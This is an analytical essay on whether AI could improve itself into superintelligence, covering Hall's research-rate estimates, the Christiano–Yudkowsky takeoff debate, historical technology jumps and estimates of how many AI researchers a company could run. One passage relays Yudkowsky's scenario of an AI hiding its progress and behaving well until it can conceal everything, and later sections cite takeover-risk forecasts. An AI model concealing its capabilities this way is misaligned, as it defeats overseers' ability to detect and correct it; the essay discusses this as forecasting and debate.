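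According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann wanted to find the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires. He was not thinking of AI research. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that he set aside crystals, which in a sense copy themselves as they grow, because he was interested in copies that can inherit mutations. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved that a threshold of this kind exists in an abstract model, where most systems produce offspring with less reproductive ability than their own.

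These results make a threshold for self-improving AI plausible, but they do not show where it lies. Every lineage of cells that has evolved was above von Neumann's critical size, although no cell understands anything. A threshold therefore need not require much intelligence.

AI researchers had a more practical reason to expect self-improvement to stall. For half a century they had built learning programs, such as AM and EURISKO, that did well for a while and then stopped improving. Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agreed that many particular programs were limited in this way and asked whether every possible program had to be.

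Hall based his model on the theory of computation, in which a computer with a small set of basic abilities can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He used "universality" for a similar level in learning, at which a program can improve itself without limit. A program that can only build its equal has not reached this level. If people build a human-level AI, that AI should be able to build another like itself, but the process could stop there.

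One argument against universality is that chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. People also do much of their learning in set phases and then level off. Another argument is that the failed programs either learned only within a narrow area or needed people to program knowledge into them. A further difficulty is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one leaves the learner unable to cope with sizeable problems.

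Most of the arguments on the other side show only that a ceiling is not inevitable. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that can find any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. Engineers had never built a manufacturing system that could reproduce itself, but living cells do so all the time, so the failure of past machines is weak evidence about future ones. Evolution is also a search through possible designs, and it should have stopped at single-celled life if every such search stalls.

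Hall found the example of science the most convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may never give up a mistaken idea. The scientific community can continue for centuries, and it has many members with different biases, so somebody is likely to have one that suits the problem. Hall saw no upper limit to what such a community can learn. He reasoned that people who can build one human-level AI can build a machine that works like a scientific community. This is probably too confident. Science has grown by adding people and money, so its record does not show that a community of fixed size and ability would keep improving without limit.

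Hall also guessed that the average human mind is just below universality, and that research scientists, whose IQ he put at about 140, may be above it. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, Moore's law would let the same software run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could then read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He suggested that a very fast AI might take off if its IQ were 140 or 200, but might simply get a lot of work done if its IQ were 100.

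Chiang imagined a similar case, in which an AI as capable as an average programmer runs at a hundred times its normal speed for a year. This would be like locking an average person in a room for a century with a single programming task. Extra speed lets a mind do more work, but may not lead it to ideas it would never have had at normal speed.

In his 2007 paper, Hall concluded that AIs could improve themselves without limit only once there was a community of them at the level of research scientists. He expected this to make any takeoff slower than people imagined. But a large enough group of AIs, each only as good as a human scientist, would meet this requirement, so no single AI would have to be superhuman. His conclusion therefore weakens the charge of circularity he made in 2008, at least against takeoffs that begin with many AIs.

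Yampolskiy gave a reason why the threshold might be higher. Perhaps no mind is clever enough to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. He called this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. People, for example, have access to their own DNA but still do not know how it produces their intelligence. Even a system that understood itself at first could become too complicated to do so as it improved. But developers produce more capable neural networks every year without fully understanding those networks or their own brains, so self-understanding is not the only way to make something smarter. Yampolskiy guessed that the threshold was around human level, and he did not rule out a lower one.

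Some advocates of an intelligence explosion accept a threshold about this high. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set one absolute requirement, that the AI be smart enough to understand its own design. It has to compete with human experts. If it could only run a household, progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply human researchers think. Loosemore and Goertzel date the explosion from the moment such a system "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory, and they treat building it as a separate matter.

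Loosemore and Goertzel needed only one expert AI, where Hall needed a community, because an AI can be copied. Each generation of human experts has to learn everything from the beginning, but once one AI has become a world expert in some field, its owners can immediately create a community of experts by making as many copies as they have computers for. This will take longer if the first such AI needs a top supercomputer. Loosemore and Goertzel thought that industry could build perhaps hundreds of these machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. Hall expected the first human-level AI to need hardware of this kind, so the two sides disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Loosemore and Goertzel were also willing to call a rise to 1,000 times human level an explosion even if it took a century, which would be a very soft takeoff.

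### What one AI adds to a whole research community

In his 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, Hall set the threshold aside. He granted that a human-level AI could work on improving itself, and asked how much difference one such AI would make. About 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers, he estimated, and about 1% of these worked in fields related to human or artificial thinking. This gave roughly 30,000 people. He assumed that they were improving AI at the same rate as Moore's law was improving computer chips. His figures imply a rate of about 0.6 a year, so the contribution of each researcher is

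0.6 / 30,000 = 0.00002 a year.

A human-level AI that worked only on itself would thus improve by 0.002% a year and take about 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall expected it to spend only about a tenth of its resources on self-improvement, because it would also have to pay for power, space and equipment. Doubling its ability would then take about 350,000 years.

He argued that such an AI would be much better off as an accountant. It could spend its salary each year on new hardware, which would be at least 60% better than the previous year's for the same price. By the same reasoning, an AI that is good at designing chips should sell its designs and buy software improvements from others.

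The AI would benefit from working alone only once it could match Moore's law by itself. But the rate it has to match keeps rising, because chip companies such as Intel are also improving, and cheap human-level AIs would join the workforce and speed up the whole industry. Hall's conclusion holds even if his guesses are badly wrong. If the AI spends all its resources on itself, and the field's progress comes from only 300 people, the AI's contribution rises to 0.002 a year, which is still 300 times too small.

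The calculation is sound for an AI that does exactly as much research as one person. Hall made a similar point in his book *Beyond AI*, writing that an AI computer scientist would simply add one more scientist to the field. Tyler replies in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* that this scientist could be cloned, which might have a much greater effect than hiring one more person. He also suggests that a superintelligent AI might grow impatient with Intel's progress, design its own chips and overtake the company. Hall's complaint applies to this second reply, because it starts with an AI that is already superintelligent.

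Hall also gave practical reasons for delay. People take about two decades to grow up and another decade to become expert in a field, and the first human-level AI programs would be incomplete and full of bugs. He expected early human-level AIs to do the work of secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Tyler answers that enthusiasts could say that all of this happens before the takeoff begins. This fairly answers the charge of circularity, but anyone who says it concedes that people may have years of work to do first.

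The trade argument is weaker than the calculation. Hall treated the AI as an independent business that has to support itself, but a company that owns an AI can pay for its computers and have it do AI research full time. He considered this case, but thought that AI laboratories had too few resources for it to matter. That was reasonable in 2009, but it is not true of companies that now fill very large data centres. Trade also does not prevent rapid progress, so Hall's argument counts against a local takeoff more than against a fast one.

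François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a broader argument in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that no individual person can build an AI more intelligent than themselves. If anything can, it is civilisation as a whole, with billions of people and thousands of years of accumulated books, tools and mathematics. He concluded that a superhuman AI, like an individual human, would be unable to build something more intelligent than itself. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

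Chiang also thought that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisations, not individuals, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, a commentary on his essay. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the physicist David Deutsch making a similar point, that there is nothing special about AI because "we already have billions of humans". The same page replies that software has advantages over people, including speed and easy copying.

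Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that how many minds a task needs depends on the kind of minds. Evolution did not prepare people for AI research, they exchange ideas through slow speech, and every newborn has to start from scratch. An AI might have a larger and faster mind, with direct access to its own computing tools, and so do alone what people can do only together. No human could have worked out Go alone and then beaten the greatest masters, but AlphaGo Zero did this in three days. Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters.

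Both examples show that one player can do better than a very large number of people, but they are weaker evidence about AI research. Researchers can divide up the work and study thousands of different problems at once, which people who have to agree on a single chess move cannot do. AlphaGo Zero learned from exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game, using a method that human researchers had designed. An AI trying to improve AI in general has no such quick and reliable score for its ideas.

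Chollet was right that people need a civilisation to build AI, but this does not show that every possible mind would need one. MIRI's reply includes a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast as they do now. Yudkowsky guessed that this might make progress 50 times as fast, which would fit a year's work into about a week. He thought that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. He did not derive these figures from data, but if he is even roughly right, a single AI of human quality could do far more than one person's share of research, and Hall's figure of 0.00002 would no longer apply to it.

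### Thirty thousand copies

Hall also considered a case in which the 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their jobs. They then resign, let 30,000 copies of it take over, and use their salaries to rent the computers. On the first day, the copies do exactly as much research as the people did.

After that, the effective workforce grows in two ways. The same salaries rent more computing power every year as prices fall with Moore's law. The AIs' own research also makes their software more efficient. Citing a few studies, Hall assumed that software improves at about the same rate as hardware. The two rates of 0.6 add up to 1.2 a year, so after t years the AIs do as much work as

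30,000 × e^(1.2t) human researchers.

This is a growth factor of about 3.3 a year, which Hall described as roughly 300%. After two years, each of the original AIs does the work of 11 people. After ten years, the total is about 5 billion human equivalents. This total depends heavily on the assumed rate. A rate of 0.6 means hardware doubles about every 14 months. If hardware and software each doubled every 18 months, a more common estimate for Moore's law, the total after ten years would be about 310 million.

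Hall called his figure an upper bound and expected slower growth in practice. Most technologies improve exponentially at first and then level off. Memory, disks and communications improve at different rates from processors, and the slowest to improve limits the whole system. He also did not really expect an entire field to give up its jobs and salaries.

Even with these doubts, Hall's example contradicts most of the charge of circularity. Ordinary researchers build an AI only as good as themselves, and the AIs then continue without them until they can do as much research as billions of people. This might not produce a single mind far better than the best human, since the figure of 5 billion human equivalents measures quantity. But on Hall's own assumptions, self-improvement can begin at human level and go far beyond human research capacity. His remaining disagreement is about speed. The workforce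 takes almost four years to grow a hundredfold and almost six to grow a thousandfold, so this would be a soft takeoff.

The upper bound also depends on an assumption that conflicts with his calculation for a single AI. There he took progress to be proportional to the number of researchers. If 30,000 people produce a rate of 0.6, one produces 0.00002. In the example with copies, however, he left the software rate at 0.6 even after the effective workforce had grown elevenfold. If progress stayed proportional to the workforce, the rate would rise as the workforce grew. With x for the size of the workforce relative to the start, the equation would be

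dx/dt = 0.6x + 0.6x²

where the first term comes from cheaper hardware and the second from better software. Starting from x = 1, the workforce would be about ten times its original size after one year. It would become infinite shortly before the end of the fourteenth month.

Strict proportionality is almost certainly too generous, because researchers duplicate one another's work, the easiest ideas go first, and experiments take time. But Hall's alternative is also extreme, because it means that eleven times as many researchers improve software no faster than before. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky called the question of what counts as strong recursion "a common sticking point" and referred readers to *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where the AI's own level sets the pace of its improvement. Hall's example is an upper bound only if extra research effort never raises the rate of progress.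 Whether it does depends on the returns to research, which the AI's starting level does not determine.

### Which version survives

Strict circularity is not a good objection to Good, Yudkowsky or Chalmers, because they all assume that people build the first system. The threshold version is more plausible, but it does not count against advocates who accept a threshold and place it within human reach. The rate version is the strongest, and it is a serious problem for the idea that a single AI could take off as soon as it reaches ordinary human ability at AI research. If such an AI does only one person's work, the people around it will improve it far faster than it can improve itself.

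How much more than one person's work the AI must do depends on what it is compared with. Hall compared it with a field of 30,000 people, while Salamon compared it with the team that built it. Salamon's comparison is fairer for improvements that fit only that AI's design, and Hall's is fairer for general ideas, which every team borrows from the rest of the field. If an AI that does the work of 50 researchers joined a team of 50, it could double the team's output but would add less than 0.2% to the work of the whole field. It might speed up its own development considerably if the main obstacles were specific to its design, but hardly at all if the team was waiting for a new idea from elsewhere.

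Byrnes avoids this problem because in his scenario a newly discovered algorithm produces the sudden jump, and self-improvement hardly matters. An advocate who relies on self-improvement could suppose that the AI is far better than any human researcher when the takeoff begins. People would then have to build a superhuman AI researcher by ordinary means, and Hall would be right that the scenario leaves out a large part of the work. Alternatively, the AI could have ordinary human ability but run very fast or in many copies, perhaps on the spare hardware that Yudkowsky described. The takeoff would then not need a superhuman mind at the start, but it would need enough computers to do the work of a large research community.

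## The view that people and ordinary AI take the first steps gradually

Hall's objection applies only if a single AI has to raise itself to superintelligence. People use their tools to build slightly better ones, and AI is one of those tools, doing a little of the work at first and more each year. People may eventually build an AI better than any human researcher, but they will do it with the help of AIs that are only slightly worse.

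Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 example of such a loop from the technologist Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips. Better chips make the computers faster, so the design software can run more detailed simulations and take over more of the work on the next chip. The loop did not produce an explosion, and Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger.

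The example shows that a loop of this kind can start far below human level, since chip-design software has no general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about how the loop ends, because Intel still needed people for everything the software could not do, which limited the pace of each round. An AI that could replace the engineers would remove that limit, although Vinding expects other limits, such as hardware production and energy, to replace it.

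### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson described these loops in general terms in 2008, in the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and tools can aid each other in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. Tools improve fastest when the circle is short and each one helps the next a lot. These bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

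UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that keeps its improved tools to itself, would have to start another such burst and also keep nearly all the benefit. He asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that its invention would have to rank with animal brains, human brains, farming and industry.

Engelbart's team was a good test because it had much of what UberTool would need. In 1962 Engelbart published his plan for a set of rapidly improving computer tools, and he then led a skilled team that built working versions. But the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have gained the many small insights it lacked even if it had traveled through time to see modern software.

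Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team failed because its work did too little to improve the designers themselves. A computer mouse saves an engineer some time but does not improve the engineer's brain. This is a good reason not to treat the team as a test of an AI that can redesign its own thinking, but it does not show that such an AI would appear before weaker ones had spread through the economy.

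Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It is smaller if quality depends on many small choices, if information leaks, or if companies share standards and buy from one another. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less unequal results. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking much more easily by then.

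Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He accepted that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task and that they might greatly speed up economic growth. He rejected the idea that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could lose to a single person with ordinary tools and then, within weeks, take over the world. He compared this scenario to someone in the year 1000 picturing a blacksmith who forges "industry" and waves it about in a city square. He argued that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of good software modules. To pull ahead, the project would have to improve most of these modules faster than everyone else put together. If it kept its improvements secret, it would give up the income from selling them, a point close to Hall's argument for trade.

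Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow. He also pictured engineers adding and improving modules one at a time, but a single training run can improve a large neural network's translation, programming and mathematics together. One project can therefore make broad gains more easily than he assumed. His point about competition has held up better, since several companies now build models of similar ability and copy one another's methods.

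### Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots, became the leading defender of the gradual view with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of an online discussion, includes long passages from it. The basic argument has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
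2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. So an incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. In a reply reproduced in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he wrote that an AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement" will come before one that is great at it. He disputed that runaway growth has to begin suddenly, though not that AI can help develop better AI or that this will lead to such growth. By the time an AI can speed up research enormously, weaker ones should already have sped it up a good deal.

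Christiano turned this into a checkable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. He called this a slow takeoff, but it would be extremely fast by historical standards. The table's doubling times for past periods come from *Hyperbolic growth*, his short post on economic history, and the growth rates follow from them.

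| Time for world output to double | Growth per year | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | from the year 0 to 1000 |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 1860–1900, and again 1900–1940 |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 1960–1975, the fastest so far |
| about 25 years | 2.8% | recent pace |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's slow takeoff |
| 1 year | 100% | the faster phase after it |

A four-year doubling of the world economy's yearly output would be almost four times as fast as the fastest on record. In those four years, yearly output would grow by as much as it had in all of history until then.

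The past does not guarantee that growth will pass through this middle stage. Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for doublings that were not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, probably qualifies, though records from that time are sparse. The speed-up after 1300 nearly qualifies, but output had already doubled once in the preceding centuries and then fallen.

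World output is also an awkward measure of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while still too small a part of the economy to affect the total. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and the rest grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, the first four-year doubling of world output ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI's output grows fivefold every year, its growth is just as smooth, but the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling ends, so the takeoff counts as fast.

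In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests measuring progress in physical technology instead. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year. This avoids some of the trouble with measuring output, because a new battery counts as progress before millions of people have bought one. But it only measures progress after AI can do all the research, and Christiano's forecast is mostly about the period before that.

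### How often technology has jumped

The first step of Christiano's argument relies on a general impression that technology improves gradually. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, checks that impression against history. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, found measurements of progress before and after each one, and calculated how many years' worth of ordinary progress had arrived at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

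AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas and counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It called jumps of at least a hundred years large, and it called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly broke from it.

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
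| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Some events caused jumps in several trends, so 63 events account for all 88 jumps, and ten account for the large and robust ones. Grace (2020) adds that another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable brought about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of messages, and nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive.

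Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a typical technology probably has fewer. Neither of the two AI cases contained a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was roughly in line with the trend in results over the previous two years, though that is a very short period for judging a trend.

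AI Impacts found jumps more often in single features of a product, such as the height of a building, than in measures of performance close to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. Jumps occurred in 13 of the 16 feature trends but in only two of the six performance trends, and none of the performance jumps was large. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying to improve.

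Gradual first steps may be little comfort, as nuclear weapons show. They raised explosive energy per unit of weight by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The evidence on cost is weak, and it shows no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. A government that tracked only cost might have seen nothing unusual. Weight mattered much more in the war, because one bomber could now carry enough to destroy a city.

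### Yudkowsky's replies of 2021

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021. He did not deny that weaker systems come first, but he argued that people can always find something continuous in the history of an invention, even though its effects may be sudden. The pile of uranium and graphite that became the first nuclear reactor was very nearly able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it could do so. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower.

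He mainly disputed the second step of the argument. An earlier AI may contain 95% of the ideas in a later one without having 95% of its ability, or even 10% of its effect on the world. He asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo added fairly little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out protein shapes.

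*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The AI improves at a steady rate, but the effects are uneven because most human work requires at least roughly human ability.

Yudkowsky gave two further reasons why early AIs might have little visible effect. Regulation can keep a useful product off the market for years. He wrote that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would change almost nothing, because approval takes most of the time. Deception could also hide progress. An AI that can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean has good reason to behave well and wait until it is certain it can conceal everything. A small gain in skill would then change its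 behaviour completely. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

He is right that the second step does not follow from the first. A slightly worse AI has slightly less of some underlying ability, but its effects could be much smaller. However, his examples do not show that large jumps in effect are normal, since he picked them for being sudden, and chess programs improved steadily instead.

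Christiano then argued to Yudkowsky that the gap between chimpanzees and humans exists because evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. A small change could therefore make them much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from nearly zero to millions, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they should make the easy improvements as soon as they can.

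Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still stumbled on a small change with very wide effects, so AI researchers might too. He added that Christiano had given no specific reason why useful but shallower systems would transform the economy first. The intermediate stages may also be too short to help much. If animal evolution since the Cambrian period is scaled to the history of AI research, the roughly seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans become about one year.

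Christiano's explanation works best for improvements that companies know how to look for. Companies can add computing power and training data whenever doing so is profitable, and language models have advanced largely this way. But a company cannot aim for an idea that nobody has had yet, so his argument is much weaker for Byrnes's undiscovered learning algorithm.

### Why a gradual start can have a fast finish

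Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks, which people do one after another at a rate of one a week. Each year AI takes over another ten tasks, which it does almost instantly. After one year the project takes 90 weeks instead of 100, which hardly anyone outside the company would notice. After five years it takes 50 weeks. In the ninth year it goes from 20 weeks to 10, so the speed of research doubles within a year. When AI takes over the last ten tasks, human working time no longer limits the project.

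In this example, research speeds up suddenly even though the number of automated tasks rises by only ten each year. No AI has to be able to do the whole job until the end. In reality the later steps would probably come closer together, because faster research would also help automate the remaining tasks. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes this pattern, in which early programming assistants speed up AI research slightly, later systems speed it up more, and systems near human level do the vast majority of the work. The example leaves out experiments, which take time no matter who runs them.

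Christiano's forecast also allows for a gradual start followed by very fast change. If output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, it will be eight times as large after seven years. If each later doubling also took half as long as the one before, all the rest would fit into the eighth year. Growth cannot become infinite, and doubling times have not fallen since the 1970s, so this pattern is far from certain. But a world that followed it even for a while would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff and then change about as fast as Yudkowsky expects.

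A gradual start would still matter because it would give people time to test AIs slightly below human level, see how they misbehave, and persuade governments that something extraordinary is happening. Most of the warning would come while progress still looked manageable, and the period in which it was plainly out of control might last only months.

### What Christiano and others expect in late 2026

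Christiano now thinks the fast part could be very close. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lectures he gave in Toronto in November, Christiano (2026) warns of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AIs rather than people would decide what happens on Earth. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He presents such figures as personal judgements because no model or comparable past event can supply them.

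Christiano gave a shorter forecast in an interview on 16 November, saying that if nobody slows development down, there is "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year". *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his proposal that AI companies pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Without that protection, a company that built something dangerous could not safely stop, because a rival might steal it and carry on. He went further in the lectures, saying that "we may need to slow down or stop development along the current trajectory". He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation this year, but he was speaking for himself.

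He changed his mind about timing because "things have moved way faster than I anticipated", as Zvi (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His reasons included AI's performance in mathematics and computer science, and an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. That field is messier than mathematics and its experiments need more computing power, but AI companies also put much more money and attention into automating it.

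This change of position is smaller than it may seem. Christiano had long expected eventual runaway growth, and even around the time of the 2021 debate he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Zvi thinks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. In his account, AI still does more and more of the research at existing companies, with no moment at which one AI suddenly starts to improve itself.

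His 2018 forecast about the economy looks more doubtful. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027 and world output then doubles within a year, the forecast requires output to have already doubled over a four-year period ending by that date. Output has grown by about 3% a year since late 2023, so it would need to rise by more than 80% in the final year. That is very unlikely, so the takeoff would count as fast by his definition. The forecast could still come true if superintelligence arrives later, or if it arrives soon but takes several years to affect the whole economy. Meanwhile, AI research seems to be speeding up well before the economy does, much as Yudkowsky said it might.

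Others expect the whole process to be gradual. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies. But he estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

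Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks AI will probably not fully automate human work until about 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AIs will improve their own software enough to make about ten years of progress in six months on a fixed stock of computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Both start from people and AI working together, and neither assumes a superintelligence at the beginning. They disagree about how much progress better software can bring before more computers and data are needed.

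## The view that many human-level AI researchers are enough

Forecasts like Kokotajlo's, in which AI makes years of progress on a fixed stock of computers, depend on how many AI researchers those computers could run. A company whose AI matched its human researchers could run as many copies as its hardware allowed, continuously and at more than human speed, so it would not have to wait for the AI to become brilliant.

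The main current answer to the circularity objection is that people build an AI about as good at AI research as they are, and many copies of it then do a superhuman amount of work, although no single copy has a superhuman mind. Hall's 30,000 copies were a thought experiment because AI laboratories in 2009 had too few computers to run them, but the hardware now exists.

### How many researchers a company could run

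Running an AI takes far less compute than training it. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. By late 2025, OpenAI could probably perform half that many operations every day on the chips it kept for running models. A company able to train a human-level AI would therefore probably have enough hardware to run a great many copies of it.

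Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, estimated the number for OpenAI in 2025:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, for running its models. At realistic efficiency, these carry out about 10^25 operations a day.
2. Its model GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The chips could therefore produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After checking this against the number of messages ChatGPT sends, Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.
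3. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of human work would take 800,000 to 8 million.
4. Dividing 19 trillion by these figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Comparing the AI's token output with human thought gives a higher estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so the AI's output would match that of 80 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

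Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, made a similar estimate for AI research. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, a figure from a benchmark of AI research tasks, and got 20 million researchers. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the number would be 2 million or 200 million. By Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI companies together have about 10,000 employees, and not all of them do research.

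None of these millions of researchers exists yet. Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. The argument would still hold if each AI researcher cost 100 times as much to run, because Epoch AI's 7 million would shrink to 70,000, still more than twice Hall's whole field. At 1,000 times the cost, only 7,000 would be left, fewer than the companies already employ. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all these chips for research.

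The estimates measure work per day, so a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. Hardware that does the work of 7 million people could instead run about 230,000 copies at thirty times human speed, if the chips can generate text that quickly for each copy. Fast copies are more useful for work in which each step depends on the one before, because thirty people cannot finish a single chain of reasoning thirty times as fast as one person.

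### Whether more and faster researchers can replace smarter ones

A workforce can become larger or faster without becoming smarter. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises rapidly far beyond the human level.

The argument for runaway progress that Hutter found most compelling, which he quoted from a 1996 text by Yudkowsky, relies on AIs getting faster and doesn't require them to get cleverer. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs as capable as people take over the research. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years if factories could keep up.

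Hutter also imagined a society of software minds in which everything speeds up evenly. Its members would notice no change. If they ran a thousand times as fast as people, outsiders would see them do a century of work in about five weeks, but none of them would be more intelligent than before. Hutter expected such a society to go through a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

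Advocates can reply that doing AI research faster leads to smarter AI. Human researchers have built successive generations of AI without becoming any smarter themselves. If AIs of the same ability do the same work faster, the next, smarter generation will arrive sooner.

Numbers and speed can make up for the lack of a superhuman mind only if the AIs are skilled enough to make real progress. A million copies of an AI that cannot build a more intelligent one would only get stuck sooner. Hutter assumed that the members of his society are intelligent enough to construct a more intelligent next generation.

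Above that minimum, quality may still matter more than numbers. Chan and colleagues concede that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. They give this as a reason progress could be faster than their formula suggests, since each gain in ability would help more than the same gain in numbers. But it also means millions of copies of a mediocre AI could contribute much less than their number suggests.

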